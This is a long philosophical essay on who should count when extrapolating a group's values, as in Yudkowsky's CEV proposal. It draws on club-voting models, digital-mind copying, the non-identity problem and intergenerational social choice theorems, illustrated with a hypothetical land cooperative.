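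Removing people from a collective is risky because they then depend on the goodwill of others, while people who are added can always reconsider. Adding people is also risky, because newcomers can capture a group, as the English mental health association feared when Scientologists applied in large numbers. If the developers brought in a thousand friends, the conservers would keep their votes but lose all their influence.

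Yudkowsky accepted that a majority might use CEV to remove a minority. He imagined 80% of humanity voting to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to make sure the 20% grew up as selfish as everyone else. The second method would be harder to notice because the list of members would stay the same. He disliked even the milder option of giving wiser and kinder people more weight, which he thought "smacks of disenfranchisement". Still, he would have let a majority of extrapolated people choose it.

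Yudkowsky's main safeguard was a possible Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge could stop a purge. But Yudkowsky thought any good future was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people today, so the judge would have to tell a moral disaster from an improvement that only looks like one.

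If the result was unacceptable, he would have let the programmers try another base, such as an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He allowed about three attempts in all. He said that going through many bases to find one you personally liked would be gerrymandering. The people who run the procedure can therefore capture it too, by choosing the base.

The cooperative could instead require a two-thirds majority for any change of membership. That would stop the conservers from expelling the developers, but it would also keep out the newcomers, who had the support of only 54 founders. To block the expulsion but still admit the newcomers, somebody would have to write a rule that makes removing people harder than adding them. The founders might well approve of such a rule, but a majority could later repeal it unless it were also hard to change.

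Making rules hard to change is also risky. Zurn notes that the original American constitution protected only three things from amendment, permanently or for twenty years, and that all three helped protect the power of the slave states. Yudkowsky, who refused to write a bill of rights into CEV himself, guessed that humanity would add one in the next version and might make it binding forever, "even if we change our minds later". A group that did this would use its power of revision to end that power, at least on some questions.

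Turnover might restrain a majority without any special rule. The conservers expect to lose their majority in the seventh year, so they have a reason to establish the habit of respecting minorities before they become one. But they have an equally good reason to expel the developers in the sixth year, while they still can, because permanently changing the membership would largely remove the risk of being outvoted later.

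A group can't rely on reflection alone to stop a faction from taking control by changing the membership. It also needs rules that protect members who might be removed, and the people who design the first procedure have to provide them. This weakens the claim that nobody has to make the right choice at the start, though a designer who protects existing members from expulsion decides much less than one who fixes the membership permanently.

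### Can anyone extrapolate a process?

Extrapolation starts from the values of particular people, but a collective understood as a process has no fixed list of people. One way around this is to pick a date and extrapolate the values of whoever is a member then. That brings back the problem of choosing the date, although the choice matters less if those people can revise the list of members.

Another way is to extrapolate the whole process, as a forecaster predicts the path of a hurricane. Groups may be easier to predict than individuals. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would, on reflection, agree to something, though it could not be that confident about any one person. But predicting what a group will become is different from working out what it would want. The cooperative will probably have a majority for building within seven years, but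 that alone doesn't show that its members would be wiser then, since a forecaster could predict the conservers' purge just as accurately.

Ochoa Espejo also wants a theory of the people that leaves room for surprise and innovation. If she is right that peoples keep creating new things, then parts of their future depend on choices that nobody has made yet. When this makes the outcomes of an extrapolation vary widely, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He suspected that people would want CEV to give civilisation "emergency first aid" rather than do humanity's work for it.

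An extrapolation this modest suits a changing membership fairly well. The cooperative's founders and all its likely newcomers might agree that nobody should poison the spring, and someone acting for the cooperative could rely on that whatever the members later decide about who belongs. The revised membership is split 75 to 75 on whether to build houses, so the sensible course is to leave the land as it is until the members have had another round. But waiting isn't neutral, because the conservers get what they want in the meantime.

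## Whether the choice of first members settles the outcome

In economists' models of clubs, unions and alliances that vote on who may join, the starting point often has permanent effects. The boundary problem would matter little for extrapolation if the first members' influence instead faded as the group revised its membership, so that any reasonable set of founders ended up with the same values.

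### Five people on a line

Suppose five people hold positions 1 to 5 on some question, such as how much of the cooperative's land to build on. A group acts on the position of its median member, who has as many members below as above. If the number of members is even, the group acts on the midpoint between the middle two positions. Everyone wants the group's position to be close to their own, and a majority of current members must approve any change in membership.

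If persons 1, 2 and 3 are the founders, the group's position is 2. Admitting 4 and 5 would move it to 3. Person 3 would like that, but 1 and 2 would vote against it. Admitting just one of them would move the position to 2.5, and the vote would be the same. If 3, 4 and 5 are the founders, they refuse 1 and 2 for the same reason and stay at 4. If all five start together, they stay at 3, because only 1 and 2 want to move down and only 4 and 5 want to move up. The same population can therefore settle on three different memberships, each with a different position.

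A cleverer plan with several steps would not help. Among founders 1, 2 and 3, person 2 already has the ideal result, so a majority for any change would need both 1 and 3. Their distances from position 2 add up to 2, and for any other position *m*

|*m* − 1| + |*m* − 3| ≥ 2,

so no change can bring the group closer to both of them. If they are equally patient, no series of changes can please both either. Similar reasoning covers all 31 groups that these five people could form. Whoever the founders are, their position is permanent.

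British history offers a partial parallel. Before the Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* predicted that the middle-class men about to gain the vote would help workers gain it too. As Goodin recounts in Bowman's collection, the new voters were slow to do so. But Parliament gave the vote to many urban working men in 1867, so the earlier voters' resistance delayed the change without preventing it. The five-person example leaves out protest, party competition and moral argument, all of which can influence a real electorate.

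### When one vote is enough

The result also depends on the voting rule. If any single member can admit a newcomer and nobody can expel anyone, Person 3 brings in whoever is missing, and all three groups end at the same position.

| Founders | Final position if admission needs a majority | Final position if one member can admit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 4 | 3 |
| All five | 3 | 3 |

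Barberà, Maschler and Shalev study this one-vote rule in *Voting for Voters*. They assume that the founders and candidates are fixed, that the society lasts for a known number of rounds, and that nobody leaves. In their simplest version, members gain 1 for each round they spend with a friend and lose slightly more than 1 for each round with an enemy. Someone can like a person who dislikes them.

Even under this rule, members may have reason to postpone admitting a friend. In a variant of the five-person example, the founders are 1 and 2, so the group's position is 1.5, and two rounds remain. If person 2 admits person 3 at once, the position becomes 2, but person 3 will then admit 4 and 5 and move it to 3. Person 2 does better by waiting until the last round, when person 3 joins too late to admit anyone.

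Members may also admit an enemy. In one of the paper's examples, a founder has five friends and the society lasts four rounds. Each friend has one friend of their own, whom the founder dislikes. These five outsiders all like D, who likes only E. If the founder admits only the five friends at the start, they bring in the outsiders in the second round. The founder can prevent this by also admitting E, an enemy, at the start. The outsiders dislike E, so they would otherwise hesitate to admit D, who would then admit E. With E already inside, they have no reason to hesitate. The founder's friends dislike D, so they keep the outsiders out until the last round, when it is too late for anyone to follow. Ignoring the small extra penalty for enemies, the founder scores 11 by admitting E and 4 otherwise.

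The founders' preferences do not always determine who ends up in the society. If there are at least two founders, there is an equilibrium (a set of plans from which nobody gains by departing alone) in which every founder admits every candidate, friend or enemy, because nobody can keep out someone another founder admits. In another example, each of two founders wants to invite a friend who would bring in people the founder dislikes. Each gains by inviting if the other holds back, and both do worst if both invite. Either founder might hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Someone who extrapolated the founders' wishes perfectly would still have to choose between these outcomes.

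### Refusing a step because of the next one

*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts, 2015) examines majority voting in clubs that can expel members as well as admit them. Candidates stand in a fixed queue, so a club of ten always consists of the first ten people. In each period the members vote on the club's next size, taking into account how later members will vote. Roberts assumes that people further back in the queue have a stronger preference for a large club. His example is the European Union expanding eastwards. If every country wants to be near the centre of the Union, each new member will favour expanding further east than the older members do.

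Roberts proves that, under these conditions, the club grows or shrinks in one direction until it reaches a size at which it stays. There may be several such sizes. If the median member likes the present size best, the club stays at that size, which generalizes the five-person result. A club that starts larger than another never becomes the smaller of the two. These results depend heavily on the fixed queue, because members choose how many people to admit but not which ones. The cooperative can choose among individual applicants, so its membership could change in a less orderly way.

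A club can also get stuck at a size its median member dislikes. To put numbers on one of Roberts's examples, suppose the median member of a club of 10, 11 or 12 wants a club of 10. The median member of a club of 13 wants 12, and in any larger club the median member wants 15. Suppose also that the yearly loss to the median member of the club of 13 is the square of the gap between the actual size and 12. If the club stays at 13, that member loses 1 every year. If it shrinks to 12, the member loses nothing in the next year, but the club of 12 will then shrink to 10, and the member will lose 4 in every year after that. The club stays at 13 unless its median member cares less than a quarter as much about next year as about this year.

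| Starting size | Final size |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 10 |
| 13 | 13 |
| 14 or more | 15 |

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin extended this reasoning in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). They drop the queue and allow any set of arrangements in which today's decision determines who will have power tomorrow. If people are patient enough and their preferences rule out certain cycles, the arrangement a society settles on depends on where it began. In one of their examples, absolute rule survives even though a constitutional monarchy would be more popular, including with the elite. The elite refuses to introduce it because the middle class would use its new power to bring in full democracy.

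These results cast doubt on the hope that reflection will free a group from its starting point. A group that knows more can better foresee where a first step will lead, and this can deter it from taking that step. In Roberts's model, a sufficiently impatient club never gets stuck at a size its median member dislikes, but a far-sighted one may.

Foresight can also protect members. Roberts considers unions and workers' cooperatives in which everyone gains from a smaller membership as long as they keep their own place. Suppose 50 is a stable size. A club of 80 will shrink to 50, because the 50 who keep their places are a majority. A club of 100 won't if losing a place is bad enough, because the 50 who would stay are only half of the voters. A smaller cut would fail too, because some of the members who survived it would expect to lose their places in the next one. Foresight would not have saved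 the developers in our cooperative, because the conservers agreed with one another about the land and had no reason to fear a second purge.

### When members can change their minds

The voters in these models have fixed preferences, learn nothing from one another, and never come to think that an outsider deserves a place. They can also make threats, which some of the equilibria in *Voting for Voters* depend on but which would have no purpose if a procedure had direct access to everyone's wishes. A faithful extrapolation would still include preferences that come from foresight, such as person 2's wish to keep person 3 out until the last round, because they are sincere preferences about the result.

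Reflection may make the choice of founders matter less, depending on what changes people's minds. If members move halfway towards their own group's position in each round of discussion, founders 1, 2 and 3 move to 1.5, 2 and 2.5 and keep closing in on 2, while the other three founders close in on 4. Members agree more within each group, but the two groups stay just as far apart. If everyone instead moves halfway towards 3 in each round because the evidence supports it, the groups' positions go from 2 and 4 to 2.5 and 3.5, then to 2.75 and 3.25. Both approach 3 without either group admitting anyone. Person 2 might also decide on reflection that 4 and 5 are entitled to a say, and they would then be admitted by two votes to one.

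Yudkowsky wrote that different satisfactory starting definitions might settle into different ends, each best by its own standard, or might all converge on nearly the same one. If they didn't converge, he would accept any end that was a good place to live. He suggested that CEV could survey the possible starting points and ends to see whether one stands out. But in the five-person example, founders 1, 2 and 3 would choose position 2 from such a survey, founders 3, 4 and 5 would choose 4, and all five together would choose 3.

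He accepted that the programmers' choices might have a huge effect on the future, and remarked that a bird chirping outside their window might too. The comparison understates the problem, because nobody can use a bird to get the future they want, while choosing the founders would allow the gerrymandering he warned against.

### Members who can be made

The club models also assume a fixed pool of candidates, but real groups can create members. Parents have children, clubs recruit, states naturalise immigrants and companies issue shares. In *Howard Smith v Ampol Petroleum* (1974), two shareholders held 55% of an Australian company, and its directors issued enough new shares to a rival bidder to reduce their combined stake to less than 37%. The Privy Council struck down the share issue because the directors had used their power to change who controlled the company.

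Copying would upset the stable groups in the five-person example. Person 3, outvoted by 1 and 2, could gain a majority by making two exact copies of themselves. The members would then hold positions 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and the group would move to 3. If person 1 also made two copies, the group would go back to 2. The result would depend on who could make the most copies.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain how this could become practical. Software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. With enough hardware, a single digital mind whose numbers doubled every day would outnumber humanity after 33 days. Each copy could also be mature from the start, whereas a baby takes many years to reach voting age. They point out that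 ordinary democratic principles would give such a majority control of the state, including its welfare payments and property law.

Copies of a person would distort an extrapolation of a group's values as well as an election. Yudkowsky's measure of coherence rises as more people agree, so a thousand copies of one person could look like wide agreement. Moret's proposal to count whoever exists at each moment would be especially vulnerable to this distortion.

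The new minds need not be copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might protect their own position by creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They ask whether there is something wrong with engineering consent this way, and compare it to choosing children's dispositions by altering their genes. The worry is greater when the aim is to find out what a group values. If the makers design new members to share their preferences, extrapolating the new members' values mostly counts the makers' preferences again.

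### Could AI systems be members?

In Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg ask whether AI systems could qualify as members under the all-affected and all-subjected principles. They set aside the fact that AI systems are not human and ask which properties a member needs.

The all-affected principle gives a say only to those who have interests. A program built to pursue a goal has interests in a thin sense, because events can help or hinder it, but a virus has interests in that sense too. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg think most supporters of the principle mean psychological interests, which require something like consciousness, emotion or the capacity for pleasure and pain. An AI system with psychological interests would qualify for a say.

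Under one version of the all-subjected principle, being a legal person is enough for membership. Legislators can grant that status to almost anything. New Zealand has given it to a river, and Saudi Arabia has made a robot called Sophia a citizen. Existing AI systems could therefore become members as soon as legislators made them legal persons. This version makes members very easy to manufacture, and it leads back to the regress about who may decide who belongs, because existing members make the law.

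A stricter version requires members to be able to follow the law and to recognise its authority as legitimate, which takes moral judgement. In 2022, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg doubted that the AI of the time could follow the full range of laws. They cited a study of Dutch traffic law that found vague and conflicting rules made it hard to ensure that self-driving cars complied. AI has since become much better at interpreting complicated rules, so moral judgement now looks like the harder requirement. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg left open whether any AI system would ever meet it.

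None of these tests limits how many members there can be. If one digital mind is conscious, so are its exact copies. Shulman and Bostrom defend the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist. Anyone who accepts this can't exclude copies on the ground that they matter less, and needs another way to stop people from gaining influence by making copies.

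### Remedies and their costs

Shulman and Bostrom propose judging any restriction by whether people would accept it for humans who could reproduce in the same way. They imagine people making a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would probably ration births with permits, or make parents post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions might require them to share their votes with their copies.

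Shared votes work well in the five-person example, where Person 3 and the two copies would have a third of a vote each and the group would stay at 2. But after thirty years of separate lives, two people who began as one might disagree about everything and still have only half a vote each. Someone would also have to keep records of who was copied from whom, and a maker could evade the rule by altering each copy slightly and presenting it as a new individual. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether even an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the old one.

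Permits avoid the need to divide votes, but someone has to enforce them. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a forum post about democracy among minds that can be copied, thinks unlicensed copies may become a huge disenfranchised majority if they have no rights. The only alternative the commenter sees is that they gain full rights as soon as they exist, in which case the government has to repress illegal copying brutally. That may be too pessimistic, since many laws work tolerably well without perfect enforcement, but a single hidden computer could hold a great many illegal copies. Bonds also favor the rich, who can afford more of them.

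A fixed cut-off date is simpler, because nobody gains a say by creating members after it. But it also denies genuine newcomers a say. Announcing the date in advance would start a rush to create members before it. A date in the past avoids the rush but lets whoever picks it favour one side.

Courts reviewing a share issue look at its purpose. The cooperative could do the same, accepting newcomers who want to farm and refusing a thousand friends the developers recruited to win a vote. This treats honest newcomers better than a cut-off date does, but someone has to judge motives, and motives are often mixed. A religious community may welcome large families both because its members love children and because it wants to grow.

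For exact copies, shared votes seem the best of these remedies, because making a copy adds no voting power and nobody has to be excluded. But they can't be a general rule for new members, since hardly anyone thinks parents should split their votes with their children. Digital minds could fall anywhere between a copy and a child, so the cooperative would have to decide how different a new mind must be to get a full vote.

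## Whether people who may never exist can be counted

Ordinary decisions change who will exist, though few people create new members in order to win a vote. A country that builds a railway changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, its population is made up of different people than it would have been without the railway. This is awkward for anyone who wants to count future members, because the decision those members are supposed to influence also determines who they are.

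### Decisions that change who is born

Tännsjö's claim that nobody can affect people several generations ahead is part of a defence of the all-affected principle. In 2007 he set out an argument against the principle that he thought many writers took for granted without stating it:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should take part in it.
2. Ordinary political decisions affect future people.
3. Nobody can include future people in present decisions.
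4. So the all-affected principle is wrong, or at least utopian.

The conclusion follows, so a defender of the principle has to reject the second or the third premise. Some writers reject the third and would reserve seats in parliament for people who speak for later generations. Tännsjö objects that voters who don't exist yet can't hold a representative to account. He also doesn't think a group should include whichever affected people it can reach. If the people it can't reach have the most at stake, including those it can reach may only bias the result in their favour.

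He rejects the second premise instead, because of the non-identity problem, which Thomas Schwartz described in 1979 and Derek Parfit in 1984. Each person grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Parfit imagined a choice between two economic policies, one of which would slightly raise the standard of living over the next century. The choice would affect whom people married and when they had children. He thought that after three centuries nobody alive in the community would have existed under both policies.

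Necessary people are those who will exist whichever way a decision goes. Tännsjö accepts that decisions can affect them, but he thinks there will be hardly any a few generations after a major decision, except perhaps in places too isolated for the decision to matter. Everyone else is contingent, existing under one option but not the other. Contingent people who do come to exist do so because of the decision, and they would not have been better off under the alternative, because they would not have existed. Those who never exist cannot be affected.

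People who heard Tännsjö present this argument objected that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will share an interest in not living among badly stored nuclear waste. He answered that anyone born after the waste was buried whose life is worth living has reason to be glad of the policy, since without it they would never have existed. He doubted that these people could share an interest that none of them has individually. Careless storage may still be wrong, but not because it wrongs any particular person.

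The argument doesn't cover every act with distant effects. Someone who hides a tin of poisoned food might kill a person many generations later who would have existed anyway. The argument also depends on what it means to affect a person, so it doesn't count against the all-subjected principle. A permanent ban on building binds a woman born in 2150 whether or not she would have existed without it. The argument matters much less for the cooperative than for a nation or humanity as a whole, because most of the cooperative's newcomers are adults who exist whatever the members do with the land.

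Tännsjö concludes that adding up people's interests gives no guidance about the distant future. He turns to another reason for valuing democracy, that voting can be a good way to find the right answer. The idea goes back to a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If three people judge independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right 64.8% of the time. The figure rises as the group grows. On this approach, the present generation should ask what it would be morally right to leave to future people, without trying to represent them.

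This helps only if there is a right answer and people are better than chance at finding it. Tännsjö believes there is a right answer because he is a total utilitarian, who holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. But the cooperative's conservers and developers may agree about every fact and still want different things from the land. A vote would then show how many people hold each view, but it would not be evidence that the larger side was right.

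### Guardian angels

Tännsjö also considers a looser way of speaking, in which coming into existence benefits people if their lives are good and harms them if their lives are bad. Possible people then have interests that someone could represent. He imagines one policy under which 10 billion people will live very happily, and another under which 11 billion different people will have lives barely worth living. If only the people who will actually exist are represented, whichever policy is chosen gets their full approval. If all 21 billion possible people have one vote each, the second policy wins. He thinks the first result is wrong and the second is worse.

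Votes weighted by what each person has at stake would avoid this result. In a chapter of Bowman's collection, Arrhenius works out where such a vote leads. He imagines that every possible future person has a guardian angel, who votes purely in that person's interests, while living people who can vote do so for themselves. In a choice between options A and B, each vote has the weight

|*I*(A) − *I*(B)|,

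where *I*(A) measures how well the person's interests fare under A. The stake of someone who exists under only one option is their level of interests under that option, so non-existence in effect scores zero.

If existing can be better or worse for a person than not existing, this vote always ranks the options by total welfare. A person who does better under A adds *I*(A) − *I*(B) to A's lead. A person who does better under B cuts A's lead by *I*(B) − *I*(A), which changes it by the same expression, *I*(A) − *I*(B). Over the whole population, A's lead is therefore

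total of *I*(A) − total of *I*(B).

If Tännsjö's 10 billion happy people have a level of 80 and the 11 billion others have a level of 1, the angels of the first group cast 800 billion votes and those of the second cast 11 billion, so the happier population wins. But the second population would win if it had more than 800 billion people, still at level 1. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, because a vast population with lives barely worth living ranks above a smaller one whose members all flourish.

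Living people can lose such a vote too. If a policy would leave 8 billion living people 20 points worse off each, they cast 160 billion votes against it, and the angels of 161 billion extra people at level 1 outvote them. Arrhenius admits that this may look like the opposite of democracy. He thinks a reader could treat the theorem as refuting this way of representing future people, or as a new argument for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Tännsjö had already accepted the conclusion on other grounds, but still preferred to give up representing possible people.

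### If existing is never better than not existing

Many philosophers deny that existence can be better or worse for a person than non-existence, since someone who never exists is in no condition at all. If they are right, contingent people have nothing at stake, so their angels abstain or vote at random, and necessary people decide. Arrhenius notes that most future people are contingent in some choice, so present people would probably "rule the world". Whether possible people can outvote the living or have almost no say therefore depends on whether existence can be better or worse for someone than non-existence. If it can't, the result in practice leads back to the view that today's members are the right starting point.

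But if a life can't be worse than no life, the angels of people who would exist only in misery have no reason to vote either. A plan that makes the living slightly more comfortable and creates a billion wretched people would then pass, unless the living objected on those people's behalf.

The second answer can also fail to produce a ranking. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto, 2025) discusses the philosopher Larry Temkin's 1987 case, which has three possible people and three plans. A dash means the person doesn't exist under that plan.

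| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan U | 2 | 1 | – |
| Plan V | 1 | – | 2 |
| Plan W | – | 2 | 1 |

Only the first person exists under both U and V, and that person does better under U. Only the third exists under both V and W, and does better under V. Only the second exists under both W and U, and does better under W. If necessary people decide each comparison, U beats V, V beats W and W beats U. Giving the decision to people who exist under all three plans doesn't help, because no one exists under all three.

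In Temkin's case each comparison rests on one person's preference, so the circle might seem to be a product of thin support. Sakamoto proves that it is not. Suppose that one plan counts as better than another only if everyone except one person does better under it, and the remaining person doesn't do worse or can't compare the two because they exist under only one. With three people, the following six plans still form a circle, in which each is better than the next and the last is better than the first:

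(5, 3, 1), (4, 2, –), (3, 1, 5), (2, –, 4), (1, 5, 3), (–, 4, 2).

The same thing happens for any larger number of people. One way to avoid it is to compare plans only when the same people exist under both, but that rules out almost every comparison between plans for the distant future. Another is to give non-existence a score. If that score is zero, each of Temkin's plans has a total of 3 and the circle becomes a tie, but scoring non-existence at zero is the assumption that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

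### Why values are harder to count than welfare

Arrhenius uses welfare as his main example of what is at stake in the vote. He leaves open whether another measure would be better, but any measure must have a meaningful zero and allow comparisons between people. The values that people would hold on reflection don't easily meet those conditions.

One difficulty is deciding which possible people to count. If the vote weighs welfare, a person who would exist under neither option drops out, because they have no welfare under either and so no stake. Weighing values doesn't exclude such people, since a possible conserver who will not exist whatever the cooperative does would still want the land left open if she existed. For every possible conserver we can describe a possible developer who disagrees, and there is no sensible way to count them. Someone could restrict the vote to people who exist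 under at least one option, but that rule would need its own defence, because the strength of a view about the land doesn't depend on whether its holder lives there.

It is also not obvious that the values of someone who never exists should count for zero. Someone who loves a wood may want it to survive even in a world where she was never born. Her welfare in that world is nil, but by her own standards it is better than a world with neither her nor the wood. Arrhenius's formula requires a number for how strongly she holds this view, on the same scale used for everyone else.

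Arrhenius is reluctant to count every wish that affects someone's welfare. Even if what you read disgusts me so much that I'm miserable, I shouldn't have any power over it. Leaving such wishes out seems reasonable when the aim is to share power fairly, but it is harder to justify when the aim is to find out what a group values, because the founders' hope that the land will stay open after they are gone is also a wish about other people's lives.

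A decision can also bring in members whose values favour it. Suppose word of the cooperative's decision attracts like-minded people, so that 70% of newcomers favour building if it builds and 70% favour conserving if it conserves. After twenty years, when every founder has left, the members endorse the decision by 70 to 30, whichever it was. In Tännsjö's example, both possible populations were content with the choice, but they differed in welfare. Here the two possible memberships are equally satisfied, and asking them what they value doesn't help anyone choose between them.

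Evidence is scarcer too. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a paper on welfare economics, points out that nobody can elicit the preferences of people who are not yet born. Researchers could ask living people how they want to balance the interests of different generations, but economists who set discount rates don't usually do so. Even a good survey would show only what living people think is fair to later generations, not what those generations will care about.

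### Generations without end

Nations and firms rarely have a planned last day. Economists often model such a group as an endless series of generations, each with its own ranking of possible futures, and look for a rule that combines these into one ranking. Kenneth Arrow's conditions from 1951, put in terms of generations, are the usual starting point:

- The rule works whatever the generations happen to prefer.
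- If every generation prefers one future to another, the rule does too.
- The rule's ranking of two futures depends only on how the generations rank those two, and not on their opinion of a third.
- The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking from best to worst.

Arrow proved that if the number of voters is finite and there are at least three options, the only rule that meets these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences always prevail. With infinitely many voters, other rules exist, although nobody can define one explicitly.

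Choices over time bring in a further condition, which economists call stationarity. If two futures begin with the same first period, removing that period must not change which ranks higher. This stops a group from reversing its plans merely because a year has passed, and discounting at a constant rate satisfies it. Ferejohn and Page (1978), in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, proved that any rule that meets all these conditions must make the first generation the dictator. They concluded that discounting fails a test of fairness "in a surprisingly strong fashion".

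Ferejohn and Page left open whether any rule meets all the conditions. Packel (1980), in *Impossibility results in the axiomatic theory of intertemporal choice*, answered that none does, so even making the first generation a dictator doesn't work. Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, strengthened the result by showing that no rule can work for all preferences, respect unanimity and satisfy stationarity, even if it leaves some futures unranked and its rankings are inconsistent. Their proof requires only one set of preferences.

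To see how it works, suppose that each generation uses the cooperative's field as a meadow (M) or an orchard (O). The first, third, fifth and all other odd-numbered generations want an orchard in their own time, and the even-numbered ones want a meadow. The first generation has one further preference. If two plans give it the same thing, it wants the third generation to have an orchard. Consider three plans:

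| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong for everyone | M | O | M | O | M | O |
| Right for everyone | O | M | O | M | O | M |
| Wrong for the first only | M | M | O | M | O | M |

Each plan continues in the same alternating pattern for ever. Every generation prefers the third plan to the first, including the first generation, which gets a meadow either way but wants the third generation to have its orchard. So the rule must rank the third plan above the first. Both plans begin with a meadow. Removing that opening period turns the third plan into "wrong for everyone" and the first into "right for everyone". By stationarity, the rule must then rank "wrong for everyone" above "right for everyone", although every generation prefers the opposite.

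Bossert and Suzumura trace the problem to removing the first period, which moves every later use of the field one period earlier but leaves the preferences in place. The rule then applies the first generation's preferences to the second generation's use of the field. They propose removing the first generation's preferences along with its period. They also assume that each generation cares only about its own period, and that the rule ranks two futures equally whenever every generation is indifferent between them.

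With these changes, exactly one rule meets the conditions. The first generation decides, the second decides only if the first is indifferent, the third decides only if the first two are indifferent, and so on. If the founders slightly prefer firewood to a standing wood, they cut the wood down, however much every later generation would have loved it. The first generation has this power because time runs in one direction. Once the first period of a plan has passed, the rest of the plan remains, but the second period can't pass before the first.

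The assumption that each generation cares only about its own period doesn't suit a study of values. The cooperative's conservers want the land left open long after they are gone, and much of what people value about nations and institutions concerns times they won't see. In the meadow example, even a mild concern for a later generation defeats the original conditions.

The results also raise doubts about whether a group should keep to its plans at all. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a paper on designing AI agents, observes that consistency over time in a sense means rule by the first period's preferences, and treats this as a strong case against requiring consistency over a long horizon.

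### Neither the present nor the future as dictator

Another approach starts from welfare scores instead of rankings. In the 1990s the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed that a criterion for comparing endless lists of scores should be neither a dictatorship of the present nor a dictatorship of the future (summarised in Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky 1999, *Intergenerational Choice*). A criterion is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it prefers one list to another, there is a date after which no change to the scores could reverse the preference. It is a dictatorship of the future if it ignores the welfare of any finite number of generations.

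All forms of discounting break the first ban. The long-run average breaks the second, because a million miserable generations at the start would not change it. Chichilnisky's own criterion adds a discounted sum to a term for the long run. For example, it could weight the generations by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and then add the level at which welfare eventually settles. Suppose one future gives the first three generations a score of 1 and everyone later 0, and a second gives the first three 0 and everyone later 1. Under discounting alone, the first future ranks higher, by 7/8 to 1/8. With the long-run term, the second ranks higher, by 9/8 to 7/8. If the two futures had the same long-run level, their ranking would depend on the discounted sum, which gives early generations the most weight.

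But the bans can't protect every group of generations. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky allow the list to include generations that may never exist. They give odd numbers to the generations that would live if a huge meteorite struck the Earth, and even numbers to those that would live if it missed. A criterion whose long-run term depends only on the even-numbered generations satisfies both bans but ignores the distant future that would follow a strike.

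They prove that no criterion can give long-run weight to every endless group of generations, because there are too many groups that hardly overlap for each to get a positive share of a finite total. They propose protecting only groups that share a history, such as all the generations that would follow a particular event. This restriction is sensible, since few people would demand special protection for arbitrary groups such as the generations born in prime-numbered years. But someone has to draw up the tree of possible histories, and people whose branch is left out get no protection.

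A rule can also satisfy stationarity while treating all generations equally. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2026) constructed one in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance*, disproving a 2021 conjecture that the two properties were incompatible. Their rule uses a fixed list of thresholds that begins 1/2, 1/3, 2/3. It first counts how many generations fall below 1/2 in each future and ranks the future with fewer higher. If the counts are equal, it moves to the next threshold. Reordering the generations doesn't change the counts, and removing the same first generation from both futures changes both counts equally.

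The drawback is that tiny differences can outweigh enormous ones. Compare a future in which the first generation has 0.49 and all later ones have 1 with a future in which everyone has 0.5. The rule ranks the second higher because nobody falls below 1/2, even though this halves the welfare of endless later generations to raise the first one's by 0.01. Nobody should want such a rule to govern a cooperative. Dubey and colleagues offer it as proof that the earlier impossibility depended on a condition limiting sudden jumps, which their rule breaks.

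### Counting every generation and keeping to a plan

Jackson and Yariv's theorem concerns a single set of members. They proved that if the members differ in patience, a consistent group must follow one of them. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, show that the result changes when a planner also counts people in later generations. They require the planner to discount at a constant rate, give every person in every generation some positive weight, and prefer one plan to another whenever all present and future people do.

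Such a planner is possible, but has to be patient. Suppose the two cooperative members from before, whose yearly discount factors were 0.5 and 0.9, have different tastes and equal weight. Each has a successor next year with the same tastes and patience. If the planner's factor is 0.95, each member's tastes should have a weight of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 next year. The impatient member's own concern for next year supplies 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the successor's weight supplies the remaining 0.225. The patient member's concern supplies 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which leaves 0.025 for the successor.

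If the planner's factor drops to 0.8, each taste should have a weight of 0.4 next year, but the patient member alone already supplies 0.45. The successor would need a weight of −0.05, so the planner would have to count that person's wishes negatively. To give everyone positive weight, the planner must be more patient than the most patient member.

If all members share the same tastes and the group has a last date, a planner need only be more patient than the least patient member. If the group has no last date, the planner must again be more patient than the most patient member. Feng and Ke take their main result as support for the very low discount rate that the British economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate change.

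The result depends on restrictive conditions. Every generation has the same number of people, so nobody's existence depends on what the planner chooses. People care about their own period and later ones but not about the past. Children inherit their parents' tastes and patience, though Feng and Ke say their analysis doesn't require this. In the basic model, everyone is eventually replaced but values stay the same, whereas in the cooperative the whole difficulty is that newcomers have different values. Even without the inheritance assumption, someone would still have to specify what later members will want.

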